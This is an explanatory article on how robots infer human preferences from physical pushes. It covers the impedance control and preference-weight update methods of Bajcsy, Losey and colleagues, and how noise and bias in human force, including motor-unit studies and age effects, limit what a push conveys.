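# How reliably human physical corrections convey intent to learning robots

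## What a physical correction is and what it can tell a robot

A physical correction is a push, pull or twist that a person applies to a moving robot to change what it is doing. It belongs to the field of physical human-robot interaction, which studies people and robots that share a space and touch each other. Engineers have mostly treated such contact as something the robot must handle safely. Some now also treat it as information, because a person who pushes a robot probably wants something, and a robot that could infer what the person wants might need fewer pushes later. Whether it can do so depends partly on its software and partly on the human arm, which is imprecise.

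Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee past a seated person to a table. The person wants the cup carried lower, because it will break if it slips from that height, so they reach out and press the arm down as it passes. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) put volunteers in nearly this position in *Physical Interaction as Communication*.

### A disturbance or a piece of evidence

The most common response in robotics is to give way to the push and then carry on as before. Impedance control, which Neville Hogan proposed in 1985, does this by making the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to a point moving along the planned path. The spring pulls the arm back harder the further it is from that point, and the damper resists harder the faster the arm moves away from it. With a spring stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a steady downward press of 10 newtons (about the weight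 of a litre of water) lowers the cup by one centimetre. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the same press lowers it by five centimetres. The cup rises again when the person lets go, because the planned path has not changed, so a person who wants the cup low has to keep pressing all the way to the table.

Yielding protects the person, and some contact is accidental. If an elbow knocks the arm, the robot should not learn from it. Shared control, in which person and robot trade the roles of leader and follower, gives the person more influence over the motion, but *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) notes that it too leaves the robot's long-term behaviour unchanged.

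Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that a push is useful information about how the robot should do its task. They reasoned that a person who pushes on purpose must think the robot's path is wrong. The robot chose the path that scored best on its objective, so the objective is probably wrong too, and the push is evidence about how to correct it.

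Losey and colleagues compared the two responses on a seven-joint arm. Ten people corrected it in three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it closer to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. The arm only yielded in one condition, while in the other it also revised its objective and replanned the rest of the movement. People pushed for less time and with less total force when the arm learned, and their average rating of how well it understood them rose from 1.70 to 5.10 on a seven-point scale. They did not find the learning arm more predictable; one participant said that after a hard enough push it would "fall into another mode".

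The set-up made the corrections easy for the robot to interpret, though. The experimenters chose the correct path and showed it to the participants beforehand, so nobody had to work out a preference of their own. The robot also had only one thing to learn in each task, so it could misjudge how much lower to carry the cup, but it could not mistake the push for a correction of something else.

### Features, weights and misinference

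To learn from the push, the robot needs a list of things the person might care about. Its designers usually supply these as features, which are measurable aspects of the motion such as the cup's height above the table, its tilt, its distance from the person, and the length of the path. Each feature has a preference weight, a number representing how much the person cares about it. The robot scores a path by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results along the path. It then plans the path that scores best under its current estimate of the weights. If that estimate favours a short path and gives height no weight, the score is the same whether the cup is at 10 or 40 centimetres, and the arm takes the straight line.

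The person touches the arm at one place for perhaps a second, which by itself gives little information about the rest of the path. The robot therefore constructs an intended trajectory, an estimate of the path the person wanted, by bending the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push while keeping both ends fixed. It then compares the features of the two paths and adjusts its weights to match. If the intended trajectory runs lower, for example, closeness to the table gains weight. A learned weight is more useful than a corrected path because it applies in other settings, so a robot that has learned to stay close to one table will also stay close to a second one.

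A push seldom changes only one feature. A person pressing the arm down from a chair may also pull it slightly towards themselves and tip the cup. The corrected trajectory then differs from the planned one in height, distance and tilt, although the person only wanted to change the height. If the robot estimates that the person likes the cup close by, it has made a misinference, which is a change in the estimated preference weights that the person did not mean to cause. The person then has to push the cup away again, and that push can also change features they did not mean to change.

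Even a clean push reveals less about a person's intent than it seems to. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) treats a correction as a comparison in which the corrected motion is better than the one it replaced, but not necessarily the best. Someone who pushes the cup down from a height of 40 centimetres to 20 may have preferred 10 but stopped because 20 was good enough.

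### What a push carries

A robot with suitable sensors can take several things from the same push.

| Part of the correction | What it may indicate about the cup |
|---|---|
| Whether the person intervenes | Whether the motion is acceptable |
| When the person intervenes | Which part of the motion prompted the objection |
| Direction | Which feature is wrong, and which way to change it |
| Strength | How large a change the person wants |
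| Duration | How much of the path the change concerns |
| Place of release | Where the person is content to leave the cup |

These features are not equally informative in every task. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 3,585 corrections from a study in which 120 people supervised a real robot arm as it put shapes into holes. For each correction, it considered when the person intervened, where they grasped the gripper, the initial direction and speed, and where they let go. People let go so close to the right hole that the release point alone was almost enough to identify the goal, and timing helped only while the correction was still beginning. The cup is a harder case because the person wanted the whole path lower, not a different destination, and the release point is only one point on that path.

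### Where robots use corrections today

In shared workcells, a person can give a robot information its cameras miss by pushing it briefly. In *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2025), a robot arm worked beside a person taking apart desktop computers. When an obstacle was out of the camera's view, the person pushed the arm and the planner bent the path around it. The same researchers' later system, described in *TATIC* (2026), sorts pushes of 0.53 to 1.98 seconds into five instructions: move along a different line, leave more room, slow down, stop, or switch to another target.

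Corrections also help train manipulation policies, the neural networks that turn camera images into movements. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, fixed a handle to the end of an arm so that a person could press on it while the policy kept running. A force sensor recorded the contact, and a key on the handle let the person mark where each correction began and ended. About 50 episodes with these corrections improved success rates by over 50% on two tasks, standing books up on a shelf and fitting a belt over pulleys. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks $(ST)^2$* (2025), the teacher grasps an arm that has strayed or stalled, moves it to a better pose and lets it resume. This kind of training can work without preference weights. Xu and colleagues' network learns to reproduce the correction itself, so the robot can also learn errors that recur in the person's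 pushes.

Recent evidence on assistive robot arms shows more about why users need to correct them than about how they should do it. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) reviews findings that people differ in how they want physical help given, and that a fully autonomous assistant can leave them feeling less in control. Both findings are reasons to let users correct the robot by hand, but neither shows that pushing it would work well, least of all for users with weak or unsteady arms.

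### Noise and bias

Suppose the person with the cup wants to press with 10 newtons and, over five attempts, presses with 8, 12, 10, 12 and 8. The average is 10, as intended. The scatter around it is noise, which varies from push to push and averages out over many pushes. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 2 newtons. Dividing that by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, here 20%, which can be used to compare how steady gentle and hard pushes are.

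A second person also wants 10 newtons but delivers 13, 17, 15, 17 and 13. The standard deviation is again 2 newtons, and the coefficient of variation is lower, about 13%, so by that measure this person is steadier. Yet every push is too hard, by 5 newtons on average. This is bias, an error that keeps the same direction or sign from push to push. Averaging four pushes reduces the typical error due to noise from 2 newtons to 1, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.2, but the 5-newton bias remains. The robot cannot tell from the pushes alone whether a person wants 10 newtons and overshoots or wants 15.

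A consistent bias in the direction of a person's pushes can teach the robot about the wrong feature, whereas pushing too hard makes it carry the cup too low. If each downward press of 10 newtons comes with a pull of 3 newtons towards the body, the force points about 17 degrees away from the intended direction. Losey and colleagues simulated a person whose pushes varied randomly but were biased towards their own body. A robot that updated every weight after every push at first learned that distance from the person mattered, and the simulated person had to make further corrections to undo this. The researchers assumed this bias for the simulation and did not measure it in real people.

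Noise is also a problem, because averaging it out requires repeated corrections. A person may push the cup only two or three times on its way to the table, and if the robot replans after each push, the person is correcting a slightly different motion each time.

The same force also requires more effort from some people than from others. Researchers who study muscles therefore often express a force as a percentage of maximum voluntary contraction (MVC), the greatest force a person can produce with a given muscle group. The 10-newton push is 10% of MVC for someone who can press down with at most 100 newtons, and 25% for someone whose limit is 40 newtons.

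### From intention to inference

People can make mistakes in deciding whether to correct a robot, before they touch it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each supervise a robot through 64 placements of coloured shapes. The robot headed for the right hole 75% of the time for half of the participants and 25% of the time for the rest. People supervising the poor robot failed to correct 11.3% of its failing moves, compared with 2.8% for the good robot. They corrected 9.8% of the good robot's moves that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the poor one. The researchers had predicted the reverse. They suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt. A person may therefore let a robot carry a cup too high without pushing it down, and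 a robot that treats the absence of a push as approval will learn the wrong thing. The study could measure these errors because each shape had a right hole, but when the task depends on a person's preferred height, only that person could say which corrections were missing.

The force the muscles then produce is noisy, may be biased, and can change as the arm tires. Pushing harder also doesn't guarantee a more careful correction. In the same study, physical effort, calculated from the torque people applied over the whole correction, rose only weakly with the precision of the result.

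The person applies this force to a robot that is moving and pushing back. How far the cup drops depends on the stiffness of the robot's controller as well as on the person, so the displacement alone does not reveal the force. Xu and colleagues point out that a position recorded while a person is holding the robot is an incomplete record, because the robot will behave differently once the person lets go. They also warn that switching abruptly from robot to human control adds unintended jolts to the data, so their policy keeps running during the correction and the person feels its pull through the handle.

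Sensors add their own errors. Artificial skin is hard to fit and wire, so Song and colleagues estimate contact from the arm's joints. They measure the torque at the joints, subtract the torque that a model of the arm predicts, and attribute the difference to the person. The system registers a contact only after the difference has stayed above a threshold for several samples in a row, so it can miss a light tap. The average error was 0.665 newton-metres. For a single joint half a metre from the hand, that corresponds to a force of about 1.3 newtons, or 13% of a 10-newton push. The error is also only an indirect check, because it was calculated against the arm's own torque sensors rather than a separate measurement of the force.

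The last step is inference, and even an accurately measured push can have several meanings. TATIC's average F1 score across its five instructions was 0.904 (F1 combines missed cases with false alarms, and 1 is perfect). But it often confused "guide" with "yield", because people express both by pushing sideways. It scored only 0.583 when it used just the force and the arm's planned speed. Adding information about the situation raised the score to 0.904, including how near the contact was to the edge of the work area, where the possible targets were and which part of the arm the person touched.

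A robot can misread the strength of a push just as easily. The planner in Song and colleagues' earlier system converts force into distance by a fixed factor, up to a cap, and the researchers set its sensitivity by hand. When the operator deliberately gave one strong push, the path swung out further than the obstacle required, and the operator had to push again to bring the arm back sooner. Someone who accidentally pushed too hard would get the same detour.

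## How a robot turns a push into an estimate of preferences

Much of the later work on learning from pushes builds on the method that Bajcsy and colleagues published in 2017. The same four researchers, with Losey as first author, described it more fully in 2021. At every time step, the robot plans a path, senses any push, bends the planned path into an estimate of the trajectory the person intended, adjusts its preference weights to match, and plans again. The researchers derived this loop by making several simplifications to an ideal calculation that is too slow for a moving arm. Most of these simplifications discard information the robot could have gotten from the push.

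### What the robot has to find out

The robot's state, $x$, consists of the positions and velocities of its joints. Its motors apply torques (turning forces) $u_r$ at those joints, and a push adds further torques, $u_h$. The method assumes that the person wants the robot to earn as much reward as possible, where the reward at each moment is

$r = \theta \cdot \phi(x) - \lambda \lVert u_h \rVert^2$

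Here $\phi$ is the list of features, each scaled between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ is the list of preference weights. Their dot product is the weighted sum of the features. The last term subtracts the squared size of the push, multiplied by a positive constant $\lambda$, because a person who wants the cup low does not want to have to hold it there.

The robot has every value in this formula except $\theta$, which only the person knows. Ideally, it would keep a belief, meaning a probability for every possible set of weights, update it after each push, and choose movements that both served the task and helped it learn. This problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for decisions in which part of the situation is hidden. Losey and colleagues note that solvers could not find exact solutions within a second even for a toy problem much smaller than controlling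 a seven-joint arm.

The researchers' first simplification is to have the robot plan as if $\theta$ were about to be revealed at the next time step. The robot then has no reason to act just to learn more, so it will never, for instance, dip the cup slightly to see whether the person objects. It also plans as if nobody will push it again, which the researchers wanted because an arm should not rely on a person to help it finish the task.

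### Why a person would push that way

To learn from a push, the robot needs a model of how people's pushes depend on their preferences. Bajcsy and colleagues used the Boltzmann-rational model, which assumes that people choose better actions exponentially more often than worse ones:

$P(u_h \mid x, u_r; \theta) = \dfrac{e^{Q(x,\, u_r + u_h;\, \theta)}}{\int e^{Q(x,\, u_r + \tilde{u}_h;\, \theta)}\, d\tilde{u}_h}$

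The left side is the probability of the push $u_h$, given the robot's state and torques and the person's weights. $Q$ is the expected total reward from this moment on if the person applies this push and the robot then acts optimally. The denominator adds up the same exponential over every push $\tilde{u}_h$ the person could have made, so that the probabilities sum to one.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a more general version of Bajcsy and colleagues' formula, in which the reward is multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$ that represents how rational the person is. Suppose a firm press on the cup would earn one unit more reward than a light one. With $\beta = 1$, the person is 2.7 times as likely to press firmly as lightly. With $\beta = 3$ they are 20 times as likely, and with $\beta = 0$ they choose at random. Bajcsy and colleagues' formula has no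 $\beta$, which is the same as setting it to 1. Jeon and colleagues derive the general formula by assuming that a person's choices fall, on average, within some margin of the best one, with a wider margin giving a lower $\beta$, and by assuming as little else as possible.

The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the weights from the push. It multiplies the old probability of each set of weights by the probability the model gives the push under those weights, then rescales the results so they sum to one. Weights that favour a low cup make a downward press likely, so they gain probability when one occurs. In this formalism, a robot that treats pushes as disturbances considers each push equally likely whatever the person wants, so its belief never changes.

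The robot also has to assume which other pushes the person could have made, and Jeon and colleagues warn that this assumption may be wrong. Someone might lower the cup by only 10 centimetres because they can't reach any further, but the model would interpret this as a choice not to lower it by 20.

### From a force to an intended trajectory

Calculating $Q$ means working out the best way to finish the task for every candidate set of weights, which again takes too long. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore replaced the question of how good a push is with the question of how good a whole path is. They calculate the intended trajectory as

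$\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1} U_h$

Here $\xi_r$ is the planned path, a list of points, one per time step, and $\xi_h$ is the intended trajectory in the same form. $U_h$ is a list of the same length that holds the push at the current time step and zeros elsewhere. The positive number $\mu$ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix $A$ links each point on the path to its neighbours, and multiplying by its inverse, $A^{-1}$, spreads the push along the path. Without that link, only the pushed point would move, leaving a spike. The 2017 version based $A$ on acceleration, while the 2021 article reports using velocity, which gives a less rounded bend.

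The idea of bending the path comes from *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2017). Their robot bent the next stretch of its path in the direction of the push and then rejoined the original path, without learning any preferences. Ten people used a wrist exoskeleton to steer a cursor around two virtual obstacles. Adding bending to impedance control reduced the average torque they applied from 4.64 to 2.25 newton-metres and the share of time they spent pushing from 58% to 21%. Collisions and tracking errors did not change significantly, although both averages were somewhat worse.

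Losey and O'Malley set $\mu$ by trial and error, raising it until the device behaved noticeably differently from ordinary impedance control. They therefore chose how force converts to distance without measuring what people mean by a push of a given strength. They also smoothed the force signal and ignored forces below a threshold to make an accidental knock less likely to bend the path.

The simplification has other drawbacks. Both ends of the path stay fixed, so a person cannot use a push to teach the robot to put the cup somewhere else. The total time also stays fixed. If a person holds the arm back because it is moving too fast, the intended trajectory falls behind at that point and then speeds up to finish on time. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that preferences about timing would need a different approach.

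A less obvious problem is that the method works with joint angles and torques, not the gripper's position. Pressing straight down on the gripper usually produces some torque at the wrist as well as the shoulder. The formula changes each joint's planned angle according to the torque on that joint, so the trajectory the robot infers the person intended may tip the cup, even if they pressed in exactly the direction they meant to.

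### The update

The robot now has two paths to compare. Writing $\Phi(\xi)$ for the features added up along a path, the Boltzmann-rational model becomes

$P(\xi_h \mid \xi_r; \theta) \propto e^{\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi_h) - \lambda \lVert \xi_h - \xi_r \rVert^2}$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". People are likely to intend paths that score well on their own weights and stay close to the planned one. The squared distance between the paths replaces the squared force, because a harder push bends the path further.

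To turn this into a probability, the robot would have to add up the right-hand side over every possible path. The researchers instead approximate the sum by treating the exponent as a quadratic around the planned path, a technique called Laplace's method. This leaves

$P(\xi_h \mid \xi_r; \theta) \approx e^{\theta \cdot (\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)) - \lambda \lVert \xi_h - \xi_r \rVert^2}$

The approximation works best when the planned path is already close to what the person wants, which is when people are least likely to push.

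Before any push, the robot has an initial estimate $\hat{\theta}^0$ (the hat marks an estimate). The researchers assume that the true weights follow a bell curve around it with variance $\alpha$. They also treat successive pushes as independent evidence, so the robot can multiply their probabilities. This ignores any connection between one push and the next, which *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* tries to account for.

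The most probable weights are then those that maximise

$\sum_{\tau=0}^{t} \theta \cdot \left(\Phi(\xi_h^\tau) - \Phi(\xi_r^\tau)\right) - \dfrac{1}{2\alpha} \lVert \theta - \hat{\theta}^0 \rVert^2$

where $\tau$ runs over the time steps up to the present one, $t$. The first part favours weights that score the intended trajectories far above the planned ones, and the second penalises moving far from the initial estimate. The effort term has dropped out because it does not depend on $\theta$. Setting the slope with respect to $\theta$ to zero gives the update rule:

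$\hat{\theta}^{t+1} = \hat{\theta}^t + \alpha \left(\Phi(\xi_h^t) - \Phi(\xi_r^t)\right)$

The new weights are the old weights plus $\alpha$ times the difference in features between the intended and planned paths. The variance $\alpha$ acts as the learning rate, so the robot takes larger steps when its initial estimate is less certain. If the formula included $\beta$, it would multiply $\alpha$, and the robot would also take larger steps when it modeled the person as more rational. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) uses $\beta$ to make the robot learn less from pushes that its features explain poorly.

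The same rule follows from a weaker assumption about people. It is a form of coactive learning, an earlier method that requires only that the corrected path be better than the planned one. How far the weights move still depends on the size of the correction. In Bajcsy and colleagues' rule, a tenth identical change in features moves the weights as far as the first did, so they keep changing until the person stops pushing. Each comparison in Wang and Fitzgerald's model, by contrast, has less and less effect once the learned values put the corrected motion clearly ahead of the one it replaced.

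### The cup with an error-free push

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The person intends to press the cup straight down with 10 newtons and does so exactly. For simplicity, the robot adjusts the cup's planned height directly rather than its own joint angles. The planned path runs level at 40 centimetres above the table, and the robot records the cup's height at the end of each of ten equal steps. The feature "near the table" falls from 1 at the tabletop to 0 a metre above it. Averaged over the ten steps, the planned path scores 0.60. The feature's weight is currently 0.

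The person presses at the fifth step. With $A$ based on velocity, the bend is deepest at that point and shrinks evenly to nothing at both ends. If the designers have chosen $\mu$ so that 10 newtons lowers the pressed point by 20 centimetres, the ten heights fall by 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 16, 12, 8, 4 and 0 centimetres. The average drop is 10 centimetres, which raises the feature by 0.10, from 0.60 to 0.70. With $\alpha = 2$, the new weight is

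$0 + 2 \times (0.70 - 0.60) = 0.20$

The robot then looks for the path that scores best under the new weight, which is not usually the intended trajectory. Suppose the robot also penalises the squared length of each step, to favour short, even motion. For one size of that penalty, the best path is a shallow curve that is again about 10 centimetres lower on average, but only 15 centimetres lower in the middle. If the penalty were half as large, the same weight of 0.20 would lower the path twice as far. A preference weight therefore has meaning only relative to the other weights.

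Losey and colleagues used a simulation to compare a robot that learns from the bent path with one that only follows it. The simulated person wanted the robot to keep the cup away from a laptop. When the robot only bent its path, each push fixed only the nearby part of the path, so the person had to keep pushing. When the robot learned a weight and replanned, it followed the preferred path after four corrections.

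The robot in the experiments always replanned the whole path from the start of the task, although replanning from the arm's current position would have been quicker. If each new plan began wherever the person had moved the arm, the controller's spring would not pull the arm back. The person would feel no resistance and could not tell by touch where the robot planned to go.

In the cup example, the update is proportional to the force, so a press of 5 newtons would raise the weight by 0.10 and a press of 15 newtons would raise it by 0.30. The rule doesn't allow for the possibility that the person pressed harder than they meant to, or at a slight angle, so any error in the strength or direction of the push produces an error in the weights.

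The bend cannot always be proportional to the force, because a press of 30 newtons would bend the middle of this path to 20 centimetres below the tabletop. Losey and O'Malley suggested rejecting any bend that runs into a known obstacle, but a learning robot that did this would ignore the person's most forceful pushes.

How much the robot learns from a push depends on how long the push lasts as well as how hard it is. The example counts the press as a single update, but a real arm updates its weights at every time step in which it senses a force, so holding the same press for twice as long changes the weight about twice as much. If one person presses gently for a second and another presses twice as hard for half a second, the weight changes by roughly the same amount, even if they want different heights.

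### What a single estimate leaves out

The robot in this example keeps only the most probable weights, known as the maximum a posteriori estimate, instead of the full belief. It therefore ends up with the number 0.20 and no record of how uncertain that estimate is. This is probably the most harmful of the simplifications, because one push often has several possible explanations.

*Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) describes a person who pushes a coffee-carrying robot away from a laptop next to a table. The push moves the arm away from both, but the person may want the coffee carried over the table. A robot that keeps only its best estimate of the person's preferences learns to avoid both, as if the person had asked it to. A robot that keeps a full probability distribution over those preferences would be confident about the laptop but unsure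 about the table. It could then set up a situation that would reveal the preference, or avoid the table until it had more information.

The problem grows with the number of features because the update rule adjusts the weight of every feature that changed, in proportion to the change. Losey and colleagues also tested a version that updates only the feature that changed most.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that the person sometimes move the objects instead of pushing the robot. The robot replays the same motion while the person edits a virtual scene, so only the moved object can explain the change. In one test, the laptop stood beside a cup that the robot did not need to avoid. None of their models learned that only the laptop mattered when they were trained on corrections to the robot, but one came close when trained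 on edits to the scene. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so the test does not show whether ordinary users would find editing the scene easier.

Losey and O'Malley's 2018 remedy keeps the update rule but replaces the fixed learning rate $\alpha$ with a Kalman gain, a matrix that the robot recalculates after each correction. The gain is larger for weights the robot is less certain of and shrinks when the robot expects corrections to be noisy. In the 2017 method, the simplified probability formula shifts the bell curve around the estimate but keeps its variance at $\alpha$ after every push, so storing the whole curve would not record any increase in certainty.

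Losey and colleagues tried to measure how much their shortcuts reduced performance. In their simulation, a point robot carried a cup across a plane, and the person wanted the cup kept near the table. They compared their method with a slower one that kept a full belief about the person's preferences, and measured regret, the reward lost compared with the path the person wanted. When the simulated person followed the Boltzmann-rational model, normalised regret was 0.62 for the fast method and 0.55 for the slower one. They called the difference negligible compared with the much larger regret of a robot that did not learn.

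That comparison probably understates the loss. The simulation had one unknown weight, which could only be 0 or 1, so the robot could not confuse one preference with another as in the laptop example. The researchers had also chosen $\alpha$ to make the first update of the two methods match. The slower method also used the first simplification, in which the robot never acts in order to learn, so the loss from that simplification remains unknown.

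### The first test with people

The ten-person study tested the whole loop on a real robot by comparing a learning arm with one under plain impedance control. Each participant tried every task twice with each version of the arm, and the order of the versions varied between participants. They first practised on a separate task in which the arm came too close to them. All ten had technical backgrounds, and none had used this robot before.

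Task cost, force and interaction time were all lower with the learning arm, each with a p-value below 0.0001. The researchers calculated cost as the difference between the arm's path and the correct path, measured only on the one feature that needed correcting. The reported statistics suggest that they treated all 120 trials as independent, although the trials came from only ten people, which would make the p-values too small. The survey analysis, which did compare results person by person, also found large differences on three of the four themes.

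| Survey theme (1 to 7, higher is better) | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| The robot worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Predictability: its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Predictability: its response was not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

Neither difference in predictability was significant. This is unsurprising, since a push on the learning arm changes a hidden weight and the arm then replans its whole path instead of springing back. People did slightly better on their second attempt with impedance control but not with the learning arm, and the researchers suggest that impedance control may be easier to get used to.

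Part of the saving in effort came from the choice of comparison. If an arm returns to the wrong path after a push, the person has to hold it away from that path for the rest of a 15-second movement, so almost any robot that remembered the push would have needed less force. The study did not include a robot that bent its path without learning weights, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from learning them.

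The experimenters chose the desired path, so the results show only that people can convey an instructed goal to a robot by pushing it. The study did not test whether pushes would also convey a private preference, which may be vague or change as the person watches the arm move.

The study also did not measure how accurate the pushes were. Participants could see the arm's new path and push again if it was wrong, so someone who pressed too hard could then press the other way. Success therefore depended on the person and the robot correcting each other's errors, and people could teach the arm even if their individual pushes were poor evidence of what they wanted.

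## Random variation in the force people apply

Random variation in how hard a person pushes a robot directly affects the preference weights the robot learns. Researchers have measured this kind of variation for decades, but mostly in people pressing one finger or thumb against a fixed sensor for several seconds. A push on a robot is usually shorter, uses more of the arm and acts on something that moves. The laboratory measurements are therefore only a rough guide to how much the force of such pushes varies.

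### How muscles produce force

A muscle contains many motor units, each made up of a motor neuron (a nerve cell in the spinal cord) and the muscle fibres it controls. When the neuron fires, its fibres twitch and then relax. To press harder, the nervous system activates more motor units and makes the active ones fire faster, so that their twitches merge into a smoother pull.

Motor neurons fire at slightly irregular intervals, so the force wavers even when a person tries to hold it steady. How much it wavers depends on the size of the active motor units, each of which is a motor neuron and the muscle fibers it controls. The nervous system normally activates the smallest units first and adds larger ones as the force rises. In one well-studied hand muscle, the largest unit twitches about 100 times as strongly as the smallest.

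Suppose a light press uses 25 small units, which each pull with 0.04 newtons on average and fluctuate independently by 20%. Together they produce 1 newton. Their fluctuations partly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of 0.04 newtons, or 4% of the force. Adding 75 more units of the same size would raise the force to 4 newtons but the standard deviation to only 0.08, because the combined fluctuation grows with the square root of the number of units. Adding 15 units that are five times as large instead would also raise the force to 4 newtons, but the standard deviation would be 0.16, so the coefficient of variation would still be 4%.

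### Noise that grows with force

Variation that grows with the force a person produces is called signal-dependent noise. In *Sources of Signal-Dependent Noise During Isometric Force Production*, Jones, Hamilton and Wolpert (2002) looked for its source in the muscle that straightens the tip of the thumb. Five adults, with their hands fixed in place, pressed the thumb against a force sensor at six force levels, from about 20% to 70% of maximum voluntary contraction (MVC). They saw their force on a screen for three seconds, then kept up the same effort for four seconds without the display. The researchers analysed only the last four seconds, after removing any slow drift.

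The standard deviation rose roughly in proportion to the mean force. Extrapolated to full strength, it averaged 2.3% of MVC, a coefficient of variation of about 2.3%, and ranged from 0.9% to 4.5% between individuals. When the standard deviation was modeled as a power of the mean force, the exponent averaged 1.05, where 1 means exact proportion, but ranged from 0.62 to 1.86 among the five people.

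Jones and colleagues then produced the same forces by stimulating the muscle's nerve fibres with regular electrical pulses while the participants relaxed. The standard deviation was a small fraction of the voluntary level and stayed roughly flat as the force increased. When people added voluntary effort to the stimulation, the noise again tended to grow with the voluntary part of the force. The muscle fibres alone therefore could not explain why harder presses were noisier.

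The researchers gave the same explanation as the example above. In their simulation of 120 motor units, the noise of a single unit grew with roughly the square root of its force (a power of 0.47), while the noise of the whole muscle grew almost in proportion to its force (a power of 0.88). The near-proportional growth disappeared when they either gave every unit the same twitch size or activated the units in random order.

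### Strength, light pushes and age

The thumb is weak, and the force it applies is unusually variable. In *The scaling of motor noise with muscle strength and motor unit number* (Hamilton, Jones and Wolpert, 2004), six adults held steady efforts with the thumb, first finger, wrist and elbow for eight seconds at a time, without a display of their force. One participant's coefficient of variation was 3.3% at the thumb, 2.2% at the finger, 1.3% at the wrist and 0.5% at the elbow. Across all six people, the thumb was on average about 3.5 times as variable as the elbow.

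Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to the number of motor units. A strong muscle usually has more of them, so each contributes a smaller share of a given force and the units' fluctuations cancel out more. In their simulations, quadrupling the number of units halved the coefficient of variation.

This suggests that someone who presses a robot's cup down from the elbow will apply a steadier force than someone who tips it with the wrist. But the participants used one joint at a time, with the rest of the arm strapped down. Reaching out to a robot involves several joints, often with muscles working against each other, so the force may vary differently.

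Andrew Slifkin and Karl Newell found in 1999 that the amount of noise relative to force varies with how hard a person pushes. They divided the mean force by its standard deviation, which gives the inverse of the coefficient of variation, so a higher number means a steadier force. As the target force increased, this ratio rose, peaked at around 35 to 40% of MVC and then fell.

Vieluf, Temprado and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of task and age on the magnitude and structure of force*, found the same inverted U in young and older adults. Eleven people with an average age of 23 and eleven with an average age of 67 pressed a sensor with the index finger for 15 seconds while watching their force on a screen.

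| Force (% of MVC) | Coefficient of variation, young | Coefficient of variation, older | Mean ÷ standard deviation, young | Mean ÷ standard deviation, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 8% | 28 | 17 |
| 20 | 2% | 4% | 45 | 31 |
| 40 | 2% | 3% | 45 | 36 |
| 60 | 3% | 4% | 34 | 32 |
| 80 | 4% | 5% | 31 | 28 |

People probably correct robots with light forces, like those near the top of this table. Relative noise was highest at 10% of MVC in both groups, so the strength of a light touch is a less precise signal than the strength of a firmer one.

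The older group was about half as strong, with an average maximum of 29 newtons compared with 58, so the same percentage of maximum meant about half the force. Vieluf and colleagues also compared the groups at similar absolute forces. At 6 newtons, which was 10% of maximum for the young and 20% for the old, the two groups were about equally steady, but at 12 and 24 newtons the older adults were less steady. For a robot that responds to light pushes, age may therefore matter less than the comparison at equal percentages suggests.

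Other findings on age are mixed. Older adults may produce noisier force at low levels, for reasons given in *Aging impairs bimanual isometric force smoothness*. Some motor neurons die with age and the survivors take over their muscle fibres, so the remaining motor units are larger. They also fire less regularly. But in *Assessing age-related changes in brain activity*, older adults held a hand force of 15% of maximum voluntary contraction about as steadily as young adults.

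### The dispute over the cause

Jones and colleagues explain signal-dependent noise as a by-product of how muscles are organised. Nagamori, Laine and colleagues (2021) argue in *Force variability is mostly not motor noise* that this explanation is largely wrong. They accept that the force people produce varies, but dispute how much of the variation comes from motor units.

Nagamori and colleagues object mainly to the muscle model that Jones and colleagues used. In that model, the twitches of many motor units never fully fuse, even at high firing rates, which leaves too much ripple in the force. Nagamori and colleagues built a new model of a shin muscle with 200 motor units. They simulated the chemistry that makes twitches fuse, matched each neuron's firing rate to the speed of its fibres, and added a springy tendon that absorbs fast fluctuations.

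At every level of force, the new model produced less noise than researchers had measured in the shin muscles of 11 people. The noise also stopped growing steadily with force, because twitches fuse more completely as motor units fire faster. The researchers tried removing the tendon from the model, reducing the number of motor units and changing how the units were activated, but none of these changes made noise grow in proportion to force, the pattern Jones and colleagues had measured.

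Nagamori and colleagues conclude that most of the variation must come from the signals that reach the motor neurons. When a person watches their force and corrects it, for example, each correction arrives slightly late, so the force swings above and below the target once or twice a second. Reflexes and brain rhythms add faster swings.

Such signals can have a large effect because they reach many motor units at once. In the earlier example, 25 units with independent fluctuations of 20% produced a total fluctuation of 4%. If a shared signal instead makes all 25 units rise and fall together by 4%, the total fluctuates by the same 4%, and adding more units does not reduce it. The shared fluctuation grows in proportion to the force, whatever the sizes of the units.

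The electrical stimulation experiment cannot show whether noise grows with force because of how the motor neurons behave or because of a fluctuating command from the brain. The regular pulses replaced the neurons' irregular firing and the activation of small units before large ones, but they also replaced any such command. Under either explanation, the noise should then stop growing with force.

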